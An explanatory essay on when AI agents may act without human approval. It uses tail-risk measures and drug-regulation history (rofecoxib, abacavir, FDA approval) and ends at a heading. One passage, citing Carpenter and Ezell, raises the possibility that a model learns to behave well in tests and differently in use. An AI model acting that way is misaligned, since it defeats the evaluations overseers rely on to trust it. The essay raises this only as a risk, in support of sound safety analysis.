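# Reliability as a condition for letting AI act alone: average performance and the distribution of outcomes in high-stakes decisions

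## Average performance and the spread of outcomes

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars take reliability to mean more than a high success rate. A reliable system behaves the same way under the same conditions, keeps working when conditions change, fails in ways its operators can foresee, and does limited harm when it fails. AI developers mostly use a simpler test, running a model through a set of tasks and publishing the percentage it completes. That percentage is useful for comparing models, but it is not enough to decide when an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as issuing a refund or changing a database, may act without a person's approval.

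The 2022 blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that self-driving cars were slow to arrive because benchmarks scored average-case performance, while a car has to match the worst-case performance of human drivers, who in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. One reader replied that the comparison made drivers look more reliable than they are, since they can usually correct a bad decision with the next one. This is a fair point, and it applies well beyond driving, because how bad a mistake is depends partly on whether anyone can still correct it.

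### The claim and its premises

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person decides whether an assistant's proposals take effect, whereas an autonomous system's output takes effect without anyone approving it first.

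The claim rests on four premises: a person filters an assistant's errors, nobody filters an autonomous system's errors, some of the errors are grave, and nobody knows in advance which cases will fail. The conclusion depends on both of the last two. An agent that misfiles one newsletter in ten can act alone because its errors are minor, and an agent that fails only in a known type of case can hand those cases to a person.

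A calculation with invented numbers shows how much review can change the result. Suppose each success earns 1, each failure that takes effect costs 50, and a failure that a reviewer stops costs nothing. A system that acts alone and succeeds on 90% of tasks gains 0.9 per task from its successes and loses 5 from its failures, a net loss of 4.1. If a reviewer who costs 0.2 per task catches 95% of the errors and never blocks good work, the remaining errors cost 0.25 per task, and the same system earns a net 0.45. Using the system as an assistant is profitable only if the reviewer catches more than 86% of the errors.

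So it matters whether people keep reviewing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching. This is a form of oversight, but under the definitions above it is still autonomous use, because the action takes effect before anyone reviews it.

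Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model assigned these labels, and it could not see any review further downstream. If the labels are accurate, 0.8% still amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions per million. Anthropic warned that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

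### Three systems with the same average

"Average performance" can mean the share of tasks a system does correctly, or its mean gain or loss per task. The first measure ignores severity, which is how much harm a failure does, including whether anyone can undo it. The second accounts for severity but can still hide how much outcomes vary. Both summarise the distribution of outcomes, which is all the results a system can produce, with how often each occurs and how good or bad it is. The tail is the end of that distribution that contains the rare, very bad outcomes.

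Three hypothetical systems lose nothing when they succeed. System A fails on 10% of tasks and loses 1 unit each time. System B fails on 1% and loses 10 units each time. System C fails on 0.01% and loses 1,000 units each time. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, which is 0.1 units per task for all three systems.

| System | Success rate | Loss per failure | Expected loss per task | Average loss in worst 10% of cases | In worst 1% | In worst 0.01% |
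|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 99.99% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

System C has the best success rate and the worst tail. Engineers call its 99.99% success rate "four nines". In *New Paper*, three of the Princeton researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, wrote that unpredictable failure would stop being an issue for autonomous work in high-stakes settings somewhere between three and five nines. System C is within that range, but its tail shows why the success rate cannot be the only test. Four nines may be enough if a loss of 1,000 is a minor setback. If that loss is a death or a bankruptcy, the operator will also want to know how many tasks the system is going to do.

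Expected loss does not distinguish the three systems, a problem Kaplan and Garrick recognized in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the full set of answers, which can be drawn as a curve. They thought the popular formula "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues cite them as the source for a safety score that multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity, even though this is the formula Kaplan and Garrick rejected. It gives 0.1 for A, B and C alike. Rabanser and colleagues do, however, keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in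 the other 1%.

What should replace the mean? Looking only at the worst case is one answer, and a poor one for most purposes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubted that a passenger would be happy to hear that the average behaviour of a car is not to crash, but they also pointed out that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. They wanted something in between, and set out two candidates from finance. For a random loss Z and a chosen share α of cases:

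- Value at risk, VaR_α(Z), is the smallest loss z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α. Losses go beyond it in at most a share α of cases.
- Conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_t(Z) dt, is the average loss within the worst share α of cases.

Value at risk measures where the tail of bad outcomes begins, but not how far it extends. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which one robot controller produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a share of 30%, value at risk is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised it would choose the controller that can lose ten billion. System C also does well by this measure, because its value at risk at a share of 1% is zero. Conditional value at risk does take account of how large the losses in the tail are. In 2014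 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, changed its guidelines to replace value at risk with conditional value at risk for market risk.

The last three columns of the table are conditional values at risk. System A's failures fill the whole of its worst 1% of tasks, so the average loss there is 1. System B's failures exactly fill its worst 1%, with a loss of 10 each, so the average is 10. System C's failures make up only a hundredth of its worst 1%, and the rest are successes with no loss, so the average is 1,000 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99 = 10. A common shortcut is to average all losses at or above the value at risk. This works for smooth distributions but fails here, because System C's value at risk is zero and every task loses at least zero, so the shortcut gives the plain mean of 0.1. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes the weighted average that Rockafellar and Uryasev, who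 introduced the measure, proposed for lumpy distributions like this one.

The result then depends on the share chosen. At 10%, the measure cannot separate the three systems. At 1%, it ranks A as the mildest and B and C as equal. It shows C as a hundred times worse than B only at 0.01%. A share wider than the tail averages the disaster with ordinary successes, so whoever chooses the share also decides how rare a harm must be before it stops counting.

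The sensible share of worst outcomes to average over depends on the number of tasks. A clinic that gives System C a thousand tasks a year can expect a failure about once a decade, while a service that gives it a million tasks a day can expect a hundred failures daily. Narrow shares also take many trials to check. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. A risk measure can also combine several shares. Majumdar and Pavone list six axioms that they think any reasonable measure of a robot's risk should satisfy, and a theorem from finance shows that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted mix of conditional values at risk at different shares, though the choice of weights remains a matter of judgement.

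### Failures in a known place

The Princeton claim concerns both how severe failures are and whether they happen "unpredictably". Unpredictability matters even when every failure is equally severe.

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests and get 900 right. The first fails only on the 100 requests that involve a foreign currency, while the second fails on one request in ten regardless of type. With the first agent, the shop can send foreign-currency requests to a clerk and let the agent handle the other 900 without error. With the second, the shop has no basis for choosing which requests to send, so if it sends 100 to the clerk, about 90 errors remain among the other 900. To catch them all, the clerk would have to check all 1,000 requests, and the shop would be using the agent only as an assistant. The first agent can therefore act alone on nine-tenths of the work, but the second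 can act alone only if the shop can accept its errors.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability is just capability under another name. They concede that a perfect model would be perfectly reliable, but argue that two imperfect models with equal accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same identifiable tasks every run or on different tasks each time. Targeted repairs and sensible guardrails are possible only when the failures are consistent.

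That argument depends on the fault being identifiable. A consistent fault that nobody has found is no safer than a random one, and may be harder to notice, because running the task again reproduces the same wrong answer, while repetition can reveal random errors. If the second agent's runs erred independently, the shop could run each request three times, act where all three runs agreed and send the rest to the clerk. Out of 1,000 requests, about 270 would go to the clerk and roughly one wrong decision would get through. This would help, but it triples the computing bill, someone would have to test whether the errors are independent, and it is no use once a run has paid the money out.

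### The case for playing the averages

Someone who faces the same sort of gamble thousands of times has a decent reason to ignore rare extreme outcomes and choose the option with the best average. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) develops this argument using the example of a rescue centre that can reach only one of two accidents. It will certainly save one person if it goes to the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody if it goes to the second. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that.

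A designer, however, might set one rule for a hundred such independent choices. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The same holds for a self-driving car that can stay in lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Thoma concludes that caution in each single case looks unreasonable from the perspective of the designer or the regulator.

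This doesn't help the 90% agent in the earlier calculation, whose loss of 4.1 per task was itself an average, but it does affect the choice between Systems A, B and C. Over a million independent tasks, each has an expected total loss of 100,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a total strays from its expected value, is about 300 for A and 10,000 for C, so even C's total will usually be within 10% or so of the expected loss. An operator running that many tasks might reasonably not care which system it uses. Over a thousand tasks, however, System A will lose about 100, give or take 10, while System C will lose nothing nine times in ten and 1,000 or more otherwise.

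Repeating a good bet many times makes an overall loss very unlikely, but it also raises the largest possible loss. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Samuelson described a colleague who refused a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100 but offered to take a hundred of them, which could lose $10,000. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers likewise doubles the range of its possible losses. Samuelson thought his colleague was mistaken, because a person who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to cannot consistently want the series. Dividing the risk into smaller stakes does make it safer, as with a hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1, or the same ships shared among twice as many owners. Ross later argued in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent, and Samuelson's own footnotes allow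 for exceptions, but the advice to keep each stake small still holds.

Relying on average performance is therefore sound when the operator can absorb any single loss, gains elsewhere offset it, and someone can undo the damage. A shop whose agent overpays some refunds by a few dollars meets these conditions. The argument weakens when one failure can end the business, because the business won't survive to recover the loss. It also weakens when a shared fault makes copies of one system fail together, because the calculations above all assume that failures are independent.

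Irreversible harm is the harder case, but when the harm is death, Thoma's numbers are still a reason to choose the rule that causes fewer deaths. It would be strange to prefer the other rule because its deaths were more evenly spread. However, the person who bears the loss may have had no share in the gains, and the total does not reflect this. A patient harmed by System C gets no benefit from the 9,999 tasks that went well. Thoma accepts that people in that position may reasonably want more caution than a designer would build in, but does not decide whose attitude to risk should govern. Following the user's attitude will almost certainly make total outcomes worse, while following the designer's means that users will have to live with the consequences of choices they would not have made.

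## How drug regulators weigh rare harms

Drug regulators routinely approve products that they expect to injure some of the people who take them. They must decide how many injuries to accept from a useful medicine, usually before anyone knows how common the rarest injuries are or which patients will suffer them. An operator deciding whether an AI agent may act alone faces a similar problem, and several researchers and politicians have suggested that AI regulators copy the drug approval process.

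### What a company has to prove

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. The company tests the drug on animals and then on people, in stages. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and benefit in patients. The company then submits its results with a proposed label stating what the drug treats, who should take it and at what dose. Approval covers the uses on that label.

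The U.S. Code puts the burden of proof on the drug company. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if the tests were inadequate, or if the agency has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means well-controlled studies that qualified experts could fairly rely on. One such study can be enough if other evidence confirms it.

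Most of the evidence that a drug works consists of averages, so it is too simple to say that AI developers look at averages while drug regulators look at the worst cases. A trial of a blood-pressure drug typically compares the average fall in pressure among patients who take it with the average fall among patients who take a placebo, or dummy pill. The drug can pass even if it does nothing for some of the patients who take it.

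Researchers assess safety by recording adverse events, which are harms that occur after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) lists what the agency's reviewers consider about each kind of event, including how severe and likely it is, whether it is reversible, and whether doctors can predict, monitor or prevent it.

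Every drug can do harm, so a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks for the stated use. The FDA makes this judgement in words, using a framework that covers the disease, existing treatments, benefits and risks, with no formula or fixed limit on deaths. It judges the drug for the intended patients as a group. The FDA would refuse a drug that it expected to do more harm than good overall if nobody could tell in advance which patients would benefit, even if those patients wanted it. This partly answers the question Thoma left open about whose attitude to risk should govern, since the regulator sets an outer limit and patients and their doctors choose within it.

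The same side effect can be acceptable in one drug and disqualifying in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 patients with a certain cancer die within two years, and a new drug lowers this to 40, including 2 patients whom the drug itself kills. A regulator would have good reason to approve it, because 20 fewer patients die. A headache tablet that killed 2 in 100 would not be approved. The FDA tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and existing treatments fail, and less when safer treatments exist or the people taking the drug may be healthy, as with preventive medicines. Doctors can therefore prescribe chemotherapy that damages bone marrow as well as the tumour. They expect this damage and check a patient's blood counts before giving the next dose.

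### What 1,500 people can reveal

How much can a company learn about rare harms before approval? Suppose that n people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction. If the true rate of the reaction is p, and one person's reaction doesn't affect another's, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

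(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Regulators usually decide whether to approve a drug after surprisingly few people have taken it. ICH E1, a standard agreed on by regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States, covers medicines that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The FDA published it as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken the drug in total, many of them only briefly.

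| People who took the drug | How long | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One year | 3% |
| 300 | Six months | 1% |
| 600 | Six months | 0.5% |
| 1,500 | Any length of time | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |

The guideline gives the 3% figure for 100 people, and the other limits follow from the same rule. Even if none of the 1,500 people is injured, the true rate could still be 1 in 500. If two million people take the drug, 4,000 could be injured.

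Trials will probably miss rarer harms entirely. A reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 has about an 86% chance of not appearing among 1,500 people. In its guideline, the FDA does not expect companies to characterise events rarer than about 1 in 1,000 before approval. It asks for a larger database when a drug's benefit is small, when only a fraction of patients will benefit, or when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm. The standard is a compromise between learning about rare harms and getting treatments to patients sooner, so some of that learning happens only after the drug is on sale.

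The rule of three is also of little use when a drug makes a common illness more common, because some patients would get the illness anyway. It suits harms that stand out, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult. For common illnesses, studying more patients doesn't solve the problem, because regulators need a comparison group to tell whether there are too many cases.

### Rofecoxib and the missing comparison

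Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) came off the market even though it worked about as well as its competitors. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, so Merck hoped it would give the same relief with fewer ulcers. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, studies had not shown a significant risk of heart disease (Connecticut Public, 2004).

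The VIGOR trial tested the claim about ulcers in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, who took either rofecoxib or naproxen for a median of nine months (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*). Benefit, measured as the mean change in patients' and doctors' ratings of the disease, was similar for the two drugs. Only about 6% of patients in each group stopped treatment because it wasn't working.

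Compared with naproxen, rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of bleeding, ulcers and other serious upper-gut problems, from 4.5 to 2.1 per 100 patient-years. A patient-year is one patient taking the drug for one year, or two patients taking it for six months each. But heart attacks were more common with rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of patients on it and 0.1% of those on naproxen.

The difference in heart attacks could mean that rofecoxib causes them or that naproxen, which makes blood less likely to clot, prevents them. Bombardier and colleagues presented it as a reduction with naproxen. VIGOR could not show which explanation was right because nobody in it took a placebo. The ICH guideline had warned five years earlier that a trial comparing two active drugs does not show how often an event would happen with neither.

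The published count was also incomplete. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, reported that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, and that at least two of its authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Including them raised the rofecoxib group's count from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. According to the medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three had occurred after a cut-off date that the researchers had fixed in advance. Fixing a date in advance is good practice because it stops researchers from choosing the date after seeing the results. But three more events can matter a great deal when a conclusion depends on about two dozen.

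Three heart attacks missing from the original article affected whether rofecoxib's harm looked predictable. The article reported that the 4% of patients whose medical history called for protective aspirin had suffered 38% of the heart attacks, and that the difference between the drugs was not significant among everyone else. A doctor could have concluded that rofecoxib was safe for patients without such a history. All three missing heart attacks were in that group, and adding them raised its relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. This estimate was still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78, but Curfman and colleagues called the claimed difference between the two groups of patients misleading.

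The APPROVe trial mainly tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop growths in the bowel from returning, but its plan included a check on heart safety. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports 46 confirmed thrombotic events among the 1,287 people who took the drug and 26 among the 1,299 who took a placebo. Thrombotic events are harms from blood clots, such as heart attacks and most strokes.

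| Trial and outcome, per 100 patient-years | Rofecoxib | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR: serious upper-gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 (naproxen) | 2.4 fewer |
| VIGOR: the most dangerous of these, such as severe bleeding | 0.6 | 1.4 (naproxen) | 0.8 fewer |
| VIGOR: heart attacks, corrected count | 0.74 | 0.15 (naproxen) | 0.59 more |
| APPROVe: thrombotic events | 1.50 | 0.78 (placebo) | 0.72 more |

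In VIGOR, the gut problems that rofecoxib prevented, compared with naproxen, outnumbered the extra heart attacks associated with it. If only the most dangerous gut problems are counted, the two numbers are nearly equal, and which drug did better depends on how much worse a heart attack is than a severe bleed. An average doesn't show these choices about which events to count and how to weigh them. In APPROVe, 96.4% of people on rofecoxib had no confirmed thrombotic event, compared with 98.0% of those on placebo. The risk of an event was therefore nearly twice as high on rofecoxib, even though the two percentages are close.

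Connecticut Public reported Merck's figures of 2 million current users of the drug and more than 84 million in all. If APPROVe's excess rate had applied to all 2 million for a year, there would have been about 14,000 additional thrombotic events. This estimate is rough because the trial used the highest recommended long-term dose, and many patients took less or stopped sooner.

The trials before approval might have missed the problem. Suppose that all 1,500 people in the ICH guideline had taken rofecoxib for six months, which is more exposure than the guideline asks for. At APPROVe's rates, they would have had about 11 thrombotic events, compared with about 6 in a placebo group of the same size. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Bresalier and colleagues also said that the extra risk in APPROVe became apparent only after 18 months.

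That last finding encouraged the idea that short courses were safe. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper, which had misdescribed the statistical test behind the claim. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that the data did not show shorter courses to be safe. VIGOR had already given reason for doubt, because its patients took a higher dose for a median of nine months and the difference in heart attacks had appeared by then. A later follow-up of APPROVe's participants, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reported 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group.

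In September 2004 the board of outside experts that monitored APPROVe for safety recommended ending the trial about two months early, though it had no formal rule for when to stop. Merck then decided to withdraw rofecoxib worldwide. The FDA can withdraw an approval when new evidence means that a drug is no longer shown to be safe, but according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), it did not require this withdrawal. By then rofecoxib had been on sale for more than five years, and the VIGOR results had been published for nearly four.

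### Abacavir and a harm that doctors can foresee

Bresalier and colleagues examined whether rofecoxib's risk was concentrated in certain patients. The estimated risk was higher for people with diabetes or existing artery disease, but there were too few events to establish a real difference. Doctors therefore had no reliable way to limit the drug to patients who could take it safely.

Abacavir, a medicine for HIV, had a similar problem until researchers found a genetic marker. Some patients develop a hypersensitivity reaction in the first weeks, with fever, rash and other symptoms, and taking the drug again afterwards can kill them. The reaction was concentrated among people with one variant of HLA-B, an immune system gene. The PREDICT-1 trial, which Mallal and colleagues published in 2008, tested whether screening for that variant would prevent the reaction.

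The trial enrolled 1,956 patients. Doctors gave one group abacavir as usual, without using the genetic test. They tested everyone in the other group first and withheld the drug from carriers, who made up about 6% of patients. A skin test later confirmed reactions in 2.7% of the unscreened group and none of the screened group. With no cases among the roughly 800 screened patients who took the drug, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1 in 270, but the biology and the size of the difference both suggest that the test removed most of the danger.

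Screening also kept some patients from taking a medicine that would have been safe for them, because only about half of the carriers in the unscreened group had a confirmed reaction. Among 1,000 patients, a clinic would switch about 56 to another drug to protect about 27. This was easy to justify because other HIV drugs were available. The FDA added screening to abacavir's warnings in 2008.

Without changing the drug, the test let doctors identify which patients were at risk from abacavir, so they could keep prescribing it and give carriers something else. The refund agent that fails only on foreign-currency requests is similar, because its failures can also be predicted. The FDA applies this principle more widely. It may approve a drug for an identifiable group in whom the benefits outweigh the risks, even when they do not in the wider population.

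PREDICT-1 also shows how much evidence it takes to call a harm predictable. In VIGOR, a plausible line between safe and unsafe patients rested on a handful of heart attacks, and three more heart attacks weakened it. PREDICT-1 started with a specific hypothesis about who was at risk and tested whether acting on it worked in a large randomised trial. An AI developer who says that an agent fails only on one kind of task should expect to need a similar test, in which the agent hands over those tasks and someone measures the errors that remain.

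### Controls after approval

Approval often comes with conditions. A boxed warning, such as the one for abacavir, appears prominently in a drug's prescribing information and describes its most serious risks. A warning helps only if the prescriber reads and follows it, so the FDA can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may restrict who can supply the drug. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects around 1960 and now treats a blood cancer, is available in the United States only through such a programme. Doctors and pharmacies must enrol, and patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests. Similarly, a company can instruct an AI agent not to issue large refunds, or it can set up its payment system to block them.

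Regulators also keep collecting evidence. Doctors, patients and companies report adverse events, and the FDA looks for patterns and can order further studies. These reports work well for detecting strange and sudden harms, but much less well for harms like rofecoxib's, because a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate how often a harm occurs. Studies based on patient records had given conflicting answers about rofecoxib before a randomised trial settled the question.

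Drug companies do not always finish the follow-up studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies. When a regulator approves a drug on limited evidence because more will follow, someone has to make sure that the company finishes the studies.

Unlike rofecoxib, the related painkiller Celebrex stayed on sale, but the FDA required pharmacists to hand out a guide to its heart and stomach risks with each prescription and asked the manufacturer for a long-term safety comparison with naproxen. The agency also left open the possibility that rofecoxib could return. Regulators therefore have several options between unrestricted sale and a ban, and most of them limit who receives a drug or give those people more information about it, without changing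 the drug itself.

### The case for approving AI in the same way

Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many laws require tests or reports without giving anyone the power to refuse approval. But a company that needs approval has a reason to run more tests than it otherwise would, and to run them the way the regulator asks. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers often release new models, so this incentive should affect them too.

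The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, makes two further arguments for borrowing from the FDA. One is that regulators should judge whether a system works at the same time as whether it is dangerous. AI policy has concentrated on risk, but nobody can decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. This argument is sound, and it also applies to the choice between using AI as an assistant and letting it act alone. If an agent saves an operator very little by acting alone, even a small risk of a grave error is not worth taking.

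The institute also argues that the FDA made more information about drugs available. Before the agency existed, drug companies revealed little about their products. The FDA made them investigate and document what their drugs do, and it now publishes much of that material along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Because the FDA made updated data public in 2001, the journal's editors learned of the heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper. AI developers also run most of the tests on their own systems, and they have similar reasons to present the results favourably.

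### Where the comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for drug-style approval of the most advanced AI models exist yet, though they do not rule it out. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove medicines only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell's first doubt is about what exactly a regulator would approve.

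Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model can change after it has been tested. Its developer updates it, and other companies retrain it, connect it to new tools or put it inside larger systems. Any of these changes can alter its risks, so a safety record applies only to the version that was tested. Suppose an operator runs 30,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails on fewer than 1 task in 10,000. After an update, the operator can no longer be sure of that figure. Drug law has a shorter route for companies seeking to add a new use for a molecule they have already shown to be safe. AI would need a similarly short route for showing that a changed model is still safe for the same use.

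AI developers can test for rare harms more easily than drug developers can. They can run thousands of simulated tasks in a day and replay the same task on the old and new versions of a system, whereas a drug trial takes months or years and no patient can go back and take the placebo instead. The ICH standard of 1,500 people reflects what is practical with human volunteers, and AI developers have no reason to stop at a similar number. It is harder for them to know whether the simulated tasks resemble the real ones.

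A general-purpose model also has no single indication, the medical term for the condition a drug treats. The FDA weighs benefit against risk for a stated use, but the same model can write poems, move money and advise on chest pain. The AI Now Institute accepts that makers of such models rarely make specific claims that anyone could test. A regulator could instead approve a particular use of a model. For example, a company could ask to let a named version of an agent issue refunds of up to $100 on domestic orders, and the regulator could weigh that request much as the FDA weighs a drug's label. However, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, the businesses that use AI often lack the expertise to test it thoroughly, and the developer may not share the information they need.

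Shared faults also undermine the statistics. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent for three days and sees no failures. If the copies fail independently, it has 30,000 clean trials, and the rule of three puts the daily failure rate for each copy below 1 in 10,000. But if the danger is a fault that makes every copy fail on the same day, for example when a bank changes the format of its payment records, the company has only three independent trials. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, so the full equation is needed. Solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.63, which means the company cannot rule out a shared failure on as many as 63% of days.

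Drugs, like AI agents, can have shared faults, because every tablet contains the same molecule. But patients vary, and the harm usually reaches some of them over months or years, which gives doctors time to notice. Rofecoxib's extra cardiovascular events in the APPROVe trial were spread over three years, whereas a bad update can reach every copy of an AI agent within hours.

Conditions also change after a drug's release, since trials tend to leave out the frailest patients and monitor the rest more closely than an ordinary clinic would. VIGOR, for example, excluded people who had had a heart attack in the previous year. But the possible harms of a drug are mostly familiar. Regulators have studied liver damage for decades, and know how to look for it and what usually follows. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with advanced AI, nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong, let alone attach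 probabilities. They compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model, unlike a drug, might learn in training to behave well in tests and differently in use.

These objections are strongest for general agents whose tools and tasks change from week to week. They are weaker for a narrow system with a fixed version, a single task and known users, because a regulator can define its use, count its errors and require a new review after a change.

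After the FDA approves a prescription drug, a doctor still decides whether each patient should take it, and can stop the treatment if it goes badly. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defence that has helped when the FDA was not rigorous enough, and notes that AI has few people with similar duties. The FDA's standard of evidence is therefore a standard for releasing drugs under professional supervision. The same standard would be too low for an AI agent that acts without human approval, because it has no such supervision.

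### Trial phases and incident reports for AI

Some proposals borrow parts of the drug system other than the regulator's power to approve or refuse. In 2025 Jacqueline You and colleagues proposed in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that hospitals introduce AI tools in four phases modelled on drug trials, covering safety, efficacy, effectiveness in ordinary care and continued monitoring. Utah has applied a related idea to an AI that renews prescriptions. Doctors review its initial decisions before it may act alone. A staged release limits how many people an unknown fault can affect, but it is less useful against rare harms because the early stages, like early drug trials, involve few cases and are likely to miss them.

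In 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, called for an adverse-event reporting system for AI, with the FDA's as a reference point. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law defines these incidents narrowly, concentrating on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries. If an agent wiped a small company's customer records, the incident would probably not qualify, although such incidents could reveal a fault before it caused greater harm.

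A fuller system would need to record the model version, the tools the agent could use and whether a person had approved the action, since otherwise investigators could not tell which reports concerned the same fault. It would also need to record how many tasks similar agents had completed, because ten reports of deleted records are stronger evidence of a problem if agents did a thousand such jobs than if they did a billion. AI operators could do better on this than the FDA, which depends heavily on doctors and patients noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Software can log every action automatically, including successful ones, so an operator that kept and shared those logs could supply the failure rate that reports about medicines lack.

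## AI agents that repeat the same task

An operator can learn from logs how often an agent fails, but rarely whether it would succeed again on the same request, because most customers ask only once. A developer can test this before release by giving the agent the same task several times from the same starting point, and the results often differ.

### Passing once and passing every time

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a test of customer-service agents from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent under test talks to this customer, follows a written company policy and changes records in a simulated database. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should.

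τ-bench also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. A more lenient measure, pass@k, needs only one success in k attempts. If there are T tasks and p_t is the chance of success on task t, then

pass^k = (1/T) Σ p_tᵏ

pass@k = (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − p_t)ᵏ]

An agent's score can fall sharply when every attempt has to succeed. In early results on τ-bench's online-shop tasks, the best agents passed fewer than 50% of the tasks in a single run and fewer than 25% in all eight runs, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*. If the agents had a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, they would have passed only about 0.4% of tasks all eight times. So if the eight-run figure was anywhere near 25%, the agents must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

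Repeating a task under identical conditions misses much of the variation in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that real users phrase the same request in different ways, software services sometimes fail, and data formats change. The Princeton study behind the claim about 90% agents also covers these conditions.

### Fifteen models under changing conditions

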